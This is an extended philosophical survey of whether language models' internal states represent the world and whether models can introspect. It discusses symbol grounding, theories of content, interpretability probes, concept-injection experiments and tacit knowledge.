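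The best-known objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply. Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and his notes, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese. But this assumes he would notice if something he was computing understood Chinese, and people have no such access to what their own neurons compute. The scale also makes intuitions unreliable. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and needs about two arithmetic steps per weight to produce a token, so a man doing one step a second would take about 11,000 years to produce one.

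The systems reply shows that Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the system understands Chinese, but it doesn't explain what would make the system's states about anything. Searle could still be right that rules for handling shapes don't give the shapes meaning. Most theories of content support this claim, because they also require some relation between the system and the world.

In 1990 Stevan Harnad imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a Chinese-only dictionary, where every entry leads only to more entries. He called the problem of escaping this circle the symbol grounding problem, and proposed to solve it by connecting symbols to representations that come from the senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that replacing the symbols with vectors does not help by itself, because a language model could still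 be stuck in "a carousel of numbers".

However, text contains far more structure than a dictionary does. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who gave a GPT model sixty examples of colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name codes from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the examples paired codes and names at random. When the researchers rotated the whole set of colours, which changed every pairing but kept the relations between the colours, the model scored 36%. A few links to something outside language might therefore be enough to connect many words to the world. But the codes are also text, so the experiment does not show that the model had any link to colours.

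In Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering one of the speakers in the other's place. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail if someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so the prediction was a poor guide to what can be learned from text.

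A better point is that the octopus could not recognize a coconut if it saw one, though most people could not recognize enriched uranium either and can still talk about it. Bender and Koller could reply that people can connect "uranium" to the world through other words, such as "metal", whereas none of the octopus's words has such a connection. The thought experiment therefore doesn't settle whether a connection that runs entirely through other people would be enough for the octopus's words to be about anything.

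### Five kinds of grounding

Researchers also mean different things by "grounding". Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five senses, which the table applies to a representation of dogs.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the representation to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The system's own representations of how dogs look and sound, or of stroking one |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
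| Communicative | Another speaker's use of the word, so that both mean the same thing |
| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs, for instance in a database |

Only referential grounding connects a representation directly to dogs. The other kinds connect one representation to another, which leaves unexplained what makes the second one about dogs. This applies to Harnad's proposal too, because a mental image of a dog is also a representation.

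Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would have extremely rich connections between words, sights and movements. But like a language model, it would learn only from records of other creatures' contact with the world. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

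### Roles and matching structures

The theory most favourable to a model trained only on text holds that meaning comes mainly from a concept's role among other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, give the example of a postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or exist only as an online record. Nobody has thought of every possible stamp, so the set of stamps can't determine the concept. Roughly, something is a stamp because people pay for it in order to have a letter delivered. A model has part of the concept if its states for "stamp", "payment" and "letter" are related in the right way, and it can learn these relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text.

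This theory works best for words that do not refer to things. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model could learn the full meaning of "and" in this way. The theory works badly for names. In Hinton's network of two families, Colin has the same place in the English tree as Alfonso has in the Italian one. If we swapped every English person with their Italian counterpart, all the family relations would stay the same, so those relations can't be what makes one pattern about Colin and the other about Alfonso. A large language model has far more relations to draw on, which makes such an exact match less likely, but relations between representations still don't determine which things in the world they are about. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and the concept "dog" presumably needs it.

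Structural theories hold that internal states can represent things in the world because relations among the states match relations among the things, as distances on a map match distances between towns. Rats have brain cells that respond to particular places, and the cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, which may help the rat plan a route. Language models have similar matches. For example, their vectors for the names of similar colours tend to be close together.

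However, Williams (2025) warns in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that matches are far too easy to find. For example, distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore requires that the system's processing respond to the relations in question, and that the match help explain why the system succeeds at its tasks.

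There is some evidence that language models meet the requirement about processing. Williams discusses an experiment by Merullo and colleagues, who found a vector that changed a model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the model was about to answer "China" produced "Beijing". Often the vector only made the right capital more likely, and in 37% of cases it had no effect.

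The requirement about success is harder to test because the structure of text often matches the structure of the world. Vectors for colours might match the colours only because they match the way people use colour words. Williams suggests looking for cases where the two structures differ. For example, writers may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. Researchers could adjust a model's vectors to fit either the real pattern of capitals or the pattern in the text more closely, and see which change improved its performance more. Chen, Gan and colleagues came close to this test in 2023, when they moved models' activations along directions that seemed to encode latitude and longitude. Moving a city away from its true position made the models considerably worse at naming its country. But the researchers did not test whether the models were relying on a pattern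 in the text, so that remains possible.

### What a probe can read and what the model uses

Yetman states the requirement of use more generally. An internal state R represents a feature z if:

- R carries information about z.
- The system can exploit this information.
- Exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly where z is concerned, even when conditions change slightly.
- R is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

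The information is the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about z:

I(z, R) = H(z) − H(z | R)

H(z) is the uncertainty about z, in bits, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know R. Suppose half of a set of passages are about the brain, so the uncertainty about whether a passage is about the brain is 1 bit. If a reading is high for 90% of the passages about the brain and 10% of the others, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reading provides 0.53 bits of information.

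As the pond example showed, carrying information is not enough. A probe can also pick up something other than what its designers were looking for. Yetman cites probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained to separate true statements from false ones, using the activations of an early Llama model. The probes did well at first, but some did worse than guessing on negated versions of the statements. The probes had probably learned to detect a property that went along with truth in the training examples.

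The sparse autoencoder that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet also found a feature for brain sciences, which Yetman thinks appears to meet all four conditions. It is active for text about brain science, so it carries information. When researchers fixed it at a high value, the model named neuroscience instead of physics as the most interesting science, so later layers evidently respond to it. As with the bridge feature, the evidence is weaker for the condition about behaviour. It would be more convincing to suppress the feature and check whether the model did worse on questions about the brain, but not on questions about, say, horses.

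Even a positive result would not show whether the feature represents brains or only a kind of text. Yetman deliberately takes no position on this. To decide, we need to know what would count as a mistake.

### How a vector could be wrong

Suppose a state is active for dogs, but also for foxes at dusk. We could say that it represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents anything that is a dog or a fox at dusk and is always right. The state carries the same information under both descriptions, so we can't use that information to choose between them. A theory of content has to explain why the state is in error when it responds to a fox, since a state that could never misrepresent anything would not be a representation.

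Many philosophers think that what a state represents depends on its history. Some cells in the visual part of the brain respond to edges, and natural selection preserved them because they do. A cell that fires when no edge is there fails at its function, so it misrepresents. Learning can also give states functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore hold that a state is referentially grounded only if it carries information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training selected it for carrying that information.

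A language model trained on text can meet the requirement about information because people who deal with dogs wrote the text. The requirement about selection is harder to meet, because next-token training rewards a model only for matching text. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" correctly predicts what people write, so it is wrong only if its task is to tell the truth.

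This is why Coelho Mollo and Millière think feedback training matters. In the usual method, people compare a model's answers, partly by how truthful they are. Researchers train a second network to predict these judgements and use its scores to adjust the model. If an internal state survives this process because it helps the model give true answers, it has acquired a function that depends on how the world is, so "Warsaw" would be a mistake about Poland. Williams reaches a similar conclusion. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that prediction alone might be enough in narrow domains, as with Othello-GPT's internal board.

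One objection is that raters can reward only answers they believe. A rater who had not heard about Kraków would also prefer "Warsaw", so the training might select for agreement with raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a function does not require accuracy, since prey animals often react to predators that aren't there. This reply is fair as long as the raters' judgements usually depend on the facts, but weak for any subject on which the raters share a false belief. Training on problems whose answers a computer can check avoids this difficulty, but such problems are found mainly in subjects like mathematics and programming.

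Theories based on history also have a strange consequence, which Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment illustrates. An exact physical copy of a person forms in a swamp by pure chance. It talks and acts like the original, but it has no history, so on these theories its states are about nothing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses the philosopher Nicholas Shea's response that such a creature's states could acquire content once it began to interact with its surroundings and learn from the results. Language models do have a history of training, so the example is more of a problem for the theories themselves than for what they imply about language models.

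An internal state can have content without the system understanding what the state represents. Cells that respond to edges represent edges without understanding them, so a model's vectors could be about dogs even if the model did not understand dogs. A reader of a more recent post by Coelho Mollo and Millière objected that engineers also tune the internal states of simple industrial controllers for successful behaviour. But Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a system with such states has a mind or understands language.

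In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein combine several of these theories. They list five conditions on representation, including information, structure and selection, and argue that language models meet all five. But their evidence for different conditions comes from different experiments, such as those on Othello for information and those on colours for structure. Their argument would be more persuasive if a single internal state were shown to meet every condition.

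### Names that came from other people

Another theory holds that a word is connected to the world through a community's history of using it. On Saul Kripke's account, "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because somebody gave him that name and later speakers passed it on, each intending to use it as the previous one had. This explains how people can talk about Napoleon without having met him. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that names refer in the same way when language models use them.

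The main difficulty is whether a model can pick up a name as a speaker does, since it may not intend anything. *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025) calls Koch's strategy "needlessly controversial", and Koch defends it in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (2025). *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that models take part in human chains of communication, but allows that their sentences can have meaning and be true or false.

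Even if Koch is right, the theory applies more directly to a model's words than to its vectors. A photocopied biography of Napoleon also contains a name that refers to him, but nobody thinks the photocopier has internal states about him. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the view that even a model's new sentences could owe their meaning entirely to the human text it learned from. They find it harder to explain cases where a model makes up a new name for a new thing, because there is no human use of that name for the model to inherit.

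Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, adds that a chain of uses doesn't explain how the inherited reference guides the model's behaviour. A model can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, which requires some internal organisation that the history of the word "Paris" does not describe. The causal theory may therefore explain what a model's words refer to, but we would still need something like Yetman's conditions to show that the model's vectors represent the same things.

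### Bypassing the problem

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) argues that language models bypass the grounding problem instead of solving it, because they use content that people have already grounded. People have connected the word "Paris" to the city by visiting it, reading about it, and taking responsibility for what they say. On this view, a model learns only that people say Paris is the capital of France.

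They also give a formal test of when this borrowing works. For a person in situation h who asks a question,

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

P_AI(h) is the set of claims a person gets from the model's answer, and P_human(h) is the set of claims an ideally informed person could draw from reliable human sources. If the question is what photosynthesis needs, "light and carbon dioxide" passes the test, although it leaves out water. "Light, carbon dioxide and soil" fails because it includes a claim that is not in P_human(h). Floridi and colleagues think such failures are unavoidable for a system with no access of its own to the world.

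Meaning can be borrowed in two ways, and the slogan "inheritance is not possession" treats them as one. A photograph's caption needs a reader to mean anything. A person who has only read about enriched uranium got the concept from others, but can think about uranium without anyone interpreting their thoughts. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's vectors could be like the person's concept, because originating from people does not make them depend on an interpreter. This seems right, since otherwise most of our own thoughts about history and distant places would also need an interpreter to mean anything.

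Floridi and colleagues' argument about responsibility is better. If someone says that snow is white, other people can ask them to justify the claim and hold them to it, whereas it makes little sense to hold a model responsible in this way. But this looks like a requirement for making claims in a community, not for representing things. The brain's edge-detecting cells seem to represent edges even though they can't justify anything.

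The errors they describe do not settle the dispute either. They treat a model's invented facts as evidence that it lacks grounding, but on Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, a model can misrepresent Paris only if some of its states are about Paris. The formal test doesn't help, because it compares a model with human sources, not with the world, so a true claim that nobody could draw from those sources would also fail.

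### Images, robots and tools

Searle argued in 1980 that cameras or a robot body would not solve the problem, because a camera would only send more symbols into the room. Floridi and colleagues similarly regard images as more human-made content, and the results of web searches and computer programs as more text to process. This argument seems to apply to people too, since the eye also sends the brain only signals. Floridi and colleagues answer that human perception is richer and involves the whole body, but it is not obvious why a richer signal should be about something if a poorer one is not.

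Coelho Mollo and Millière think that whether a model's vectors are about anything depends on how the model learned, and that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient. CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match pictures with their captions. Its training rewarded it for matching whatever pairs the dataset contained, so a picture of a wolf captioned "my dog" would have taught it to connect the two. SayCan, a Google project, used a language model to break requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. But the robot's successes and failures did not change the language model, so they gave its vectors no new functions.

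In a 2020 experiment by Felix Hill and colleagues, by contrast, an agent explored a virtual room and learned that one object was called a "dax". It got a reward for picking up the dax when told to. The reward depended on the object itself, so Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's representation was about that object. They note that recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, learn from images, language and movements together. Some of these models' internal states may persist in training because they help actions succeed in the physical world.

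Tools make it harder to say what has the content. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, a chatbot with a search tool could look up the change and answer correctly, even though its weights still favoured "Warsaw". Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such cases belongs to the trained model, to the temporary state of the whole system, or to a process that includes the search.

They also raise the possibility that the contents of a model's states are partly or wholly alien. If so, when researchers label a feature "dogs", that may be only the nearest word we have for what the feature is about.

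## What people and models can report about their own representations

Models can be wrong even about how they do simple sums, so they may not be able to describe their own features better than researchers can.

### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two paths at the same time. On one path, features for the approximate size of each number combine into a total of about 92. On the other, a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for totals that end in 5. The model answers 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

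When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, and the description is partly true, since the model did combine the 6 with the 9. But the researchers found no sign that it had carried anything. Their method picks up only a fraction of what a model computes, so it could have missed a carry, though the two paths can produce the answer without one.

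The model's description of how it adds doesn't match the method it uses because it learned to describe addition from people's descriptions, and nothing in its training required its own method to match them.

The feature for 6 and 9 is an example of an abstraction that a model uses but does not describe. It was also active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports similar features in another model, Llama 3.1 8B, where some single units track the last digit of a sum and others track its tens digit.

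### The reasons people give

People also give confident but wrong accounts of how they reached an answer. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that we have little or no direct access to the processes behind our judgements. In one of their examples, described in the popular summary *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, researchers in a shopping mall pretended to run a consumer survey and asked passers-by to judge four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by four to one. Nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked about position directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

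Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer questions about their own reasons from general ideas about what causes what. A shopper who believes that people choose stockings for their quality may say that the pair on the right seemed better made. On this view, people are right about their reasons only when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. Claude's account of its sum fits this pattern, because carrying the 1 is a plausible way to get 95, whether or not the model got it that way.

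People often know the result of a mental process without knowing how it works. They can usually give their mother's maiden name at once when asked, for example, but cannot say how they found it. People can also change their minds without noticing. Writing an essay against their own opinion tends to shift the opinion of people who think they chose freely to write it. In an experiment by Bem and McConnell, people whose opinions had shifted in this way said that they had thought the same a week earlier, while people in the control group remembered their old opinions accurately.

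These experiments show that people can be badly wrong about their own minds, but they don't measure how often this happens. Johansson, Hall and colleagues remarked in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, but that no experimental programme was continuing its work.

### What a report needs to count as introspection

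Accuracy alone does not show that a report came from introspection, because a plausible guess can also be right. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for counting a report as introspective.

| Condition | Example of a report that fails it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: the report is true | Claude's claim that it carried the 1 |
| Grounding: if the state had been different, the report would have been different too | A model correctly describes itself as a language model, but only because training taught it to write this |
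| Internality: the state affects the report by an internal route, not through text the model has already written | A model notices that it keeps mentioning bread and infers that bread is on its mind |
| Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in the state, and does not just put the state into words | Researchers stimulate units that make a model write "love" just as it reaches the end of "I am thinking about" |

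The last condition is the hardest to test, and Lindsey has only indirect evidence for it. Researchers can ask the model a question that the stimulated word cannot answer by itself, such as whether it notices any unexpected thoughts. If the word is "love", a stronger tendency to write it is not enough to produce a "yes".

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's main experiment puts a known concept into a model's activations and checks whether the model reports it. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words. The prompt for the test explained that researchers could inject "thoughts" into the model, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. Meanwhile the researchers changed the activations h at one layer to

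h + α × v

where v is the concept's vector and α sets the strength of the injection. With a vector for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed to do with loudness or shouting. It did so before it had written anything that could have given the concept away.

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. When the concept was injected at the most effective strength, about two thirds of the way through the network, Opus 4.1 both detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. This rate is low but hard to explain as guessing, because the released models never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. The experiments predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

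*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes several controls. One tested whether an injection simply makes a model more inclined to say yes, and it did not have this effect on unrelated questions to which the answer was no. Another tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought in order to get a chance to write the word. The prompt was changed to let the model discuss any concept if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 in 100.

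The ability depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the injections, only 2 of 50 responses looked like introspection.

Another experiment is closer to the stocking experiment. The researchers wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called the word an accident. If they had also injected the vector for "bread" into its activations from before the word appeared, the model was more likely to say that it had meant it, and it invented a reason why bread had come to mind. So the model seems to use its earlier activations to decide whether a word was its own, but the reason it invents is no more reliable than the shoppers' reasons.

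### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Early in 2026, the debate shifted to what these models detect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection on 53.9% of the trials with a usable answer, and Llama on 31.7%. But neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

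Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". If the models were reading the injected concept badly, their wrong guesses should be near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something has happened but not what it was. Injecting "bread" also makes a model more likely to write about bread, so the model may name the right concept without recognising anything.

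Two further experiments separate detecting a change from naming it. In one, the researchers put the injected word into an earlier reply by Qwen. At one layer this raised Qwen's correct answers from 6.1% to 23.8%, while its detection rate did not rise by more than 11.4 percentage points at any layer. In the other, they stopped the injection just before Qwen began to answer. Qwen still detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection had been in a later layer.

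The result of stopping the injection early is better evidence than the frequent answer "apple", because a model that sometimes recognised the concept and otherwise fell back on a default word would also answer "apple" often. This result shows that many correct answers depended on the injection continuing to push the model towards the word. However, stopping early made no significant difference when the injection was in an earlier layer, so some recognition of content remains possible there.

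Even the detection is less reliable than the headline rates suggest. At many layers, the models were as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that they had. At the layers where this problem was smallest, Qwen still made some absurd claims, and with one setting it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still think the effect is real because Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than that. They compare it to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, with a real sense that something is unusual but a made-up explanation of what it is.

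### Whether detecting an anomaly is introspection

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel question whether even the detection is introspection. They begin with a different kind of test, in which Ji-An and colleagues sorted short descriptions of people's actions by how far each one moved a model's activations along some direction, then showed the model examples labelled high or low and asked it to label new ones. Success looks like evidence that the model can read its own activations.

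But the labels also depended on the sentences' meaning. On one version of the task, a simple classifier using only the input embeddings did at least as well as the model. In another version, Singh and colleagues trained the probe that defined the direction on shuffled labels, so the direction no longer followed the sentences' meaning. The model could still have succeeded by reading its activations, but its accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

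Concept injection avoids this problem because the text stays the same with and without the injection. It has another one. "My activations have been altered" and "something is odd here" are true on exactly the same trials, so the answers cannot show which of the two a model has detected. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, and nobody touched its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both passed the original kind of test, often reported an injected thought on these trials too. Given separate answers for a manipulated prompt and manipulated activations, they could not reliably tell them apart. (The researchers could not test Claude, since nobody outside Anthropic can inject anything into it.)

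This is good evidence that the reports do not track injections in particular. It is weaker evidence against introspection, because someone can notice a tune in their head without knowing whether they heard it on the radio that morning. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from.

Their more basic objection is about the last of Lindsey's conditions. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the length of a vector passes some limit. Its reports could be accurate, grounded and internal, even though nothing in it represents its own states as states. Testing the accuracy of the reports could not distinguish this program from a system that does monitor itself, so researchers also need to know how the model produces them.

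### The route from a state to a report

Several studies have looked for this mechanism. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that models detect injected concepts best after the further training that turns them into assistants. They also found that naming a concept relies on partly different circuits from detecting it. The same training may also limit detection, since removing directions associated with refusing requests improved it by about 50%.

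Zou, Sun and colleagues (September 2026) made the task stricter in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. A model sees ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must answer with that word's label or with "none", and only the first token of the answer counts, so it cannot draw on anything it has already written. On average, three models chose the right word 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten.

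The researchers traced these answers to two groups of attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step. Thirty-two "gate" heads in the middle layers affect whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer affect which word it picks. When they copied in gate outputs from an injection at one word and router outputs from an injection at another, the model usually picked the second word. When they reset the gate heads to their normal outputs, the model mostly stopped reporting changes.

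Zou and colleagues reply to the critics that noticing an internal anomaly counts as introspection under Lindsey's conditions, provided that the report depends on the change by an internal route and does not just translate the change into words. That seems fair as a point about the definition. But the task used the 300 concepts that had worked best in calibration, and one model, Llama 3.1 8B, often gave false alarms. With no injection, it correctly answered "none" only 63% of the time on average.

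Another question is how much a model must be able to read to succeed. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues disturbed one of nine sentences with a vector four times as long as a typical activation vector. They then compared the model's answer with a linear probe's at different points in the training of OLMo 3 32B, an open model.

| Stage of training | Probe finds the sentence | Model names the sentence |
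|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the model was only guessing, with a one-in-nine (11.1%) chance of being right, although a simple classifier, or probe, could read the answer from its activations. Even before any training, the probe found the right sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when it had learned from shuffled labels. A large disturbance evidently leaves an obvious trace. A model that learns to report this trace has internal access to one fact about itself, but this gives us little reason to expect that it could describe how it adds numbers.

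### Learning to report a preference

A disturbance from outside is an odd thing to ask a model about. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, instead asked about preferences that a model had learned in training. They trained models to choose on behalf of invented customers, such as Gregor Samsa shopping for a washing machine. Each customer had random hidden weights for five attributes, and the right choice was the machine with the higher score:

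score = p₁ × a₁ + p₂ × a₂ + … + p₅ × a₅

Here p₁ is the customer's weight for the first attribute, such as noise, and a₁ is the machine's value for that attribute, scaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. In an invented example with two attributes, suppose the weights are −0.8 for noise and −0.2 for price. A quiet, expensive machine (0.1 and 0.9) scores −0.26 and a loud, cheap one (0.7 and 0.2) scores −0.60, so the model should choose the quiet one. The researchers never mentioned the weights in training, then asked the model in a separate conversation what the weights were.

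Because the preference weights were random, a model could not guess them from common sense, as a shopper might, and it could not look back at its own choices. After 1,000 steps of training, the choices of a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters matched the hidden preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82, but the preference weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with those its choices implied. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller models learned to choose just as well but never learned to report accurately, and two of them tended to report the opposite of the preferences their choices showed.

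The difference seems to depend partly on where a model stores the preferences. The later version of the large model stored them five or six layers earlier. A model with 14 billion weights could not report its preferences after ordinary training, but it became much better at this when the researchers allowed only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers to change. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the process that puts information into words can use only information available in early enough layers. If so, a model sometimes cannot report an abstraction because it is stored too late in the layers, and different training could make it reportable.

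They also found a sign of accurate reporting that can be detected without reading the reports. For each model, they measured how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in 32 accurate models and 0.08 in 32 inaccurate ones. This suggests that accurate reports share a cause with the models' choices, as grounding requires.

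It is less clear whether the reports are about the *model*, because the question was what Gregor Samsa would want. A model that represented "Gregor hates noise" as a fact about Gregor could use it both to choose and to answer, without representing anything about itself. Accurate reports of this kind would still be useful, and they show that a model can state something it learned only by doing.

### Tacit knowledge

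A language model probably cannot report most of what happens inside it, but people also know things they cannot state. English speakers say "a big red balloon" and not "a red big balloon", yet few could state the rule. The linguist Noam Chomsky attributed such abilities to tacit knowledge of grammar. W. V. Quine objected that many different sets of rules fit the same sentences. If speakers cannot state their rules, what would make it true that they follow one set rather than another?

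Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, thinks that an account by the philosopher Martin Davies can answer Quine, and that language models can have tacit knowledge on this account. Davies was looking for something between explicit knowledge, as in a program that looks up its rules in a database, and behaviour that merely fits a rule. He set three constraints:

- The system's inputs and outputs mean something.
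- Where several steps from input to output follow a common pattern of meaning, a single mechanism inside the system is responsible for all of them.
- The inputs that belong to the pattern share a property that brings this mechanism into play.

Suppose a network completes both "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" with "Paris". It could have memorised the two sentences separately, or it could use one mechanism for both. The answers are the same either way, but researchers can distinguish the two cases by intervening on the network. If there is one mechanism, changing it will change both answers. This is also the reply to Quine, because systems that behave alike can still respond differently when someone changes their internal workings.

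Davies himself thought that neural networks fail the third constraint. A network's pattern for "coffee" differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs have no property exactly in common. Budding answers that the patterns only need to be close enough for the network to process them alike, and attributes this closeness to the embedding layer, which places similar words near each other. But that layer processes one token at a time, so it cannot match two whole sentences about the same fact. Later layers have to do that, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature suggests that they can.

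Budding's evidence for the second constraint comes from Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 edited the weights of GPT-J, an early open model, to change single facts. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should give the new answer when the question is reworded, without changing its answers about other landmarks. The edits mostly met both conditions. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Hase and colleagues later found that edits in other layers could work about as well as edits where the fact seemed to be stored, so there may be no single mechanism for the fact.

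Claude's addition may be a better example of tacit knowledge. One feature helps with both plain sums and the dates of journal volumes, and swapping it for another changes the last digit of the answer as expected. The model does not mention this method when asked how it adds, but none of Davies's constraints requires it to. If Davies is right about tacit knowledge, a model's inability to report an abstraction is no reason to deny that it has such knowledge.

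Some philosophers doubt that tacit knowledge is knowledge. People use their grasp of grammar for little besides producing and following sentences, whereas they can use a belief for many purposes. Speakers may also lack the concepts they would need to state the rules they follow. Budding leaves this dispute aside, but it also bears on understanding. If a model could use an abstraction for only one task, its understanding would be very limited, whether or not it could describe the abstraction. How widely a model can use an abstraction therefore seems a better test of understanding than whether the model can report it.

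### Giving reasons

Zagzebski and Hills expect someone who understands a matter to be able to explain the matter itself, not their own thinking about it. Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 misdescribes its method, but correctly shows that 36 and 59 make 95. If Claude can also explain other sums correctly, it meets this part of Hills's account.

False reports do mislead people, because people use each other's stated reasons to predict what they will do. A hosiery company that believed the shoppers' reasons would spend money on better stockings, when it could have moved its own pair to the right-hand end of the table. Somebody who relies on a model's explanation of its own answer can go wrong in the same way. This is a reason to distrust such explanations, but it doesn't show that the model fails to understand the subject, just as the shoppers' false reports didn't show that they failed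 to understand stockings. Requiring thinkers to report their own processes correctly would also exclude much human understanding.

People may still be better than models at reporting the results of their thinking, as opposed to the process. They can usually say what they have concluded, while the models in Lederman and Mahowald's experiments rarely identified the concept they had been given. But there may be an easier way to report a conclusion than looking inward. *Can LLMs Introspect?* mentions the philosopher Alex Byrne's view that people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. Someone asked whether they believe that Paris is in France thinks about France, not about their own mind. A language model could answer in the same way. This method would not reveal how the model adds, because thinking about 36 and 59 leads to facts about the numbers, including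 the schoolbook method, but not to the two paths that produced the answer.

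## Whether understanding has to take a human form

A system can understand a subject even if it gives a false account of its own workings. People who accept much the same evidence have reached at least five conclusions about language models: that the models understand as people do, in a different way, in fragments, at second hand, or not at all.

### The same way as people

Hinton is the most willing to say that language models understand. *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities* (Buntz, 2024) reports a talk in which he described how a model turns words into features, lets the features interact, and uses the result to predict the features of the next word. "That is understanding," he said. He built his family-tree network in 1985 as a theory of how people learn what words mean, not as a way of processing language, but its descendants now handle language fluently.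 He argued that the rival theory, that people understand language by applying symbolic rules, never worked, and that large language models are therefore the best account we have of how people understand language.

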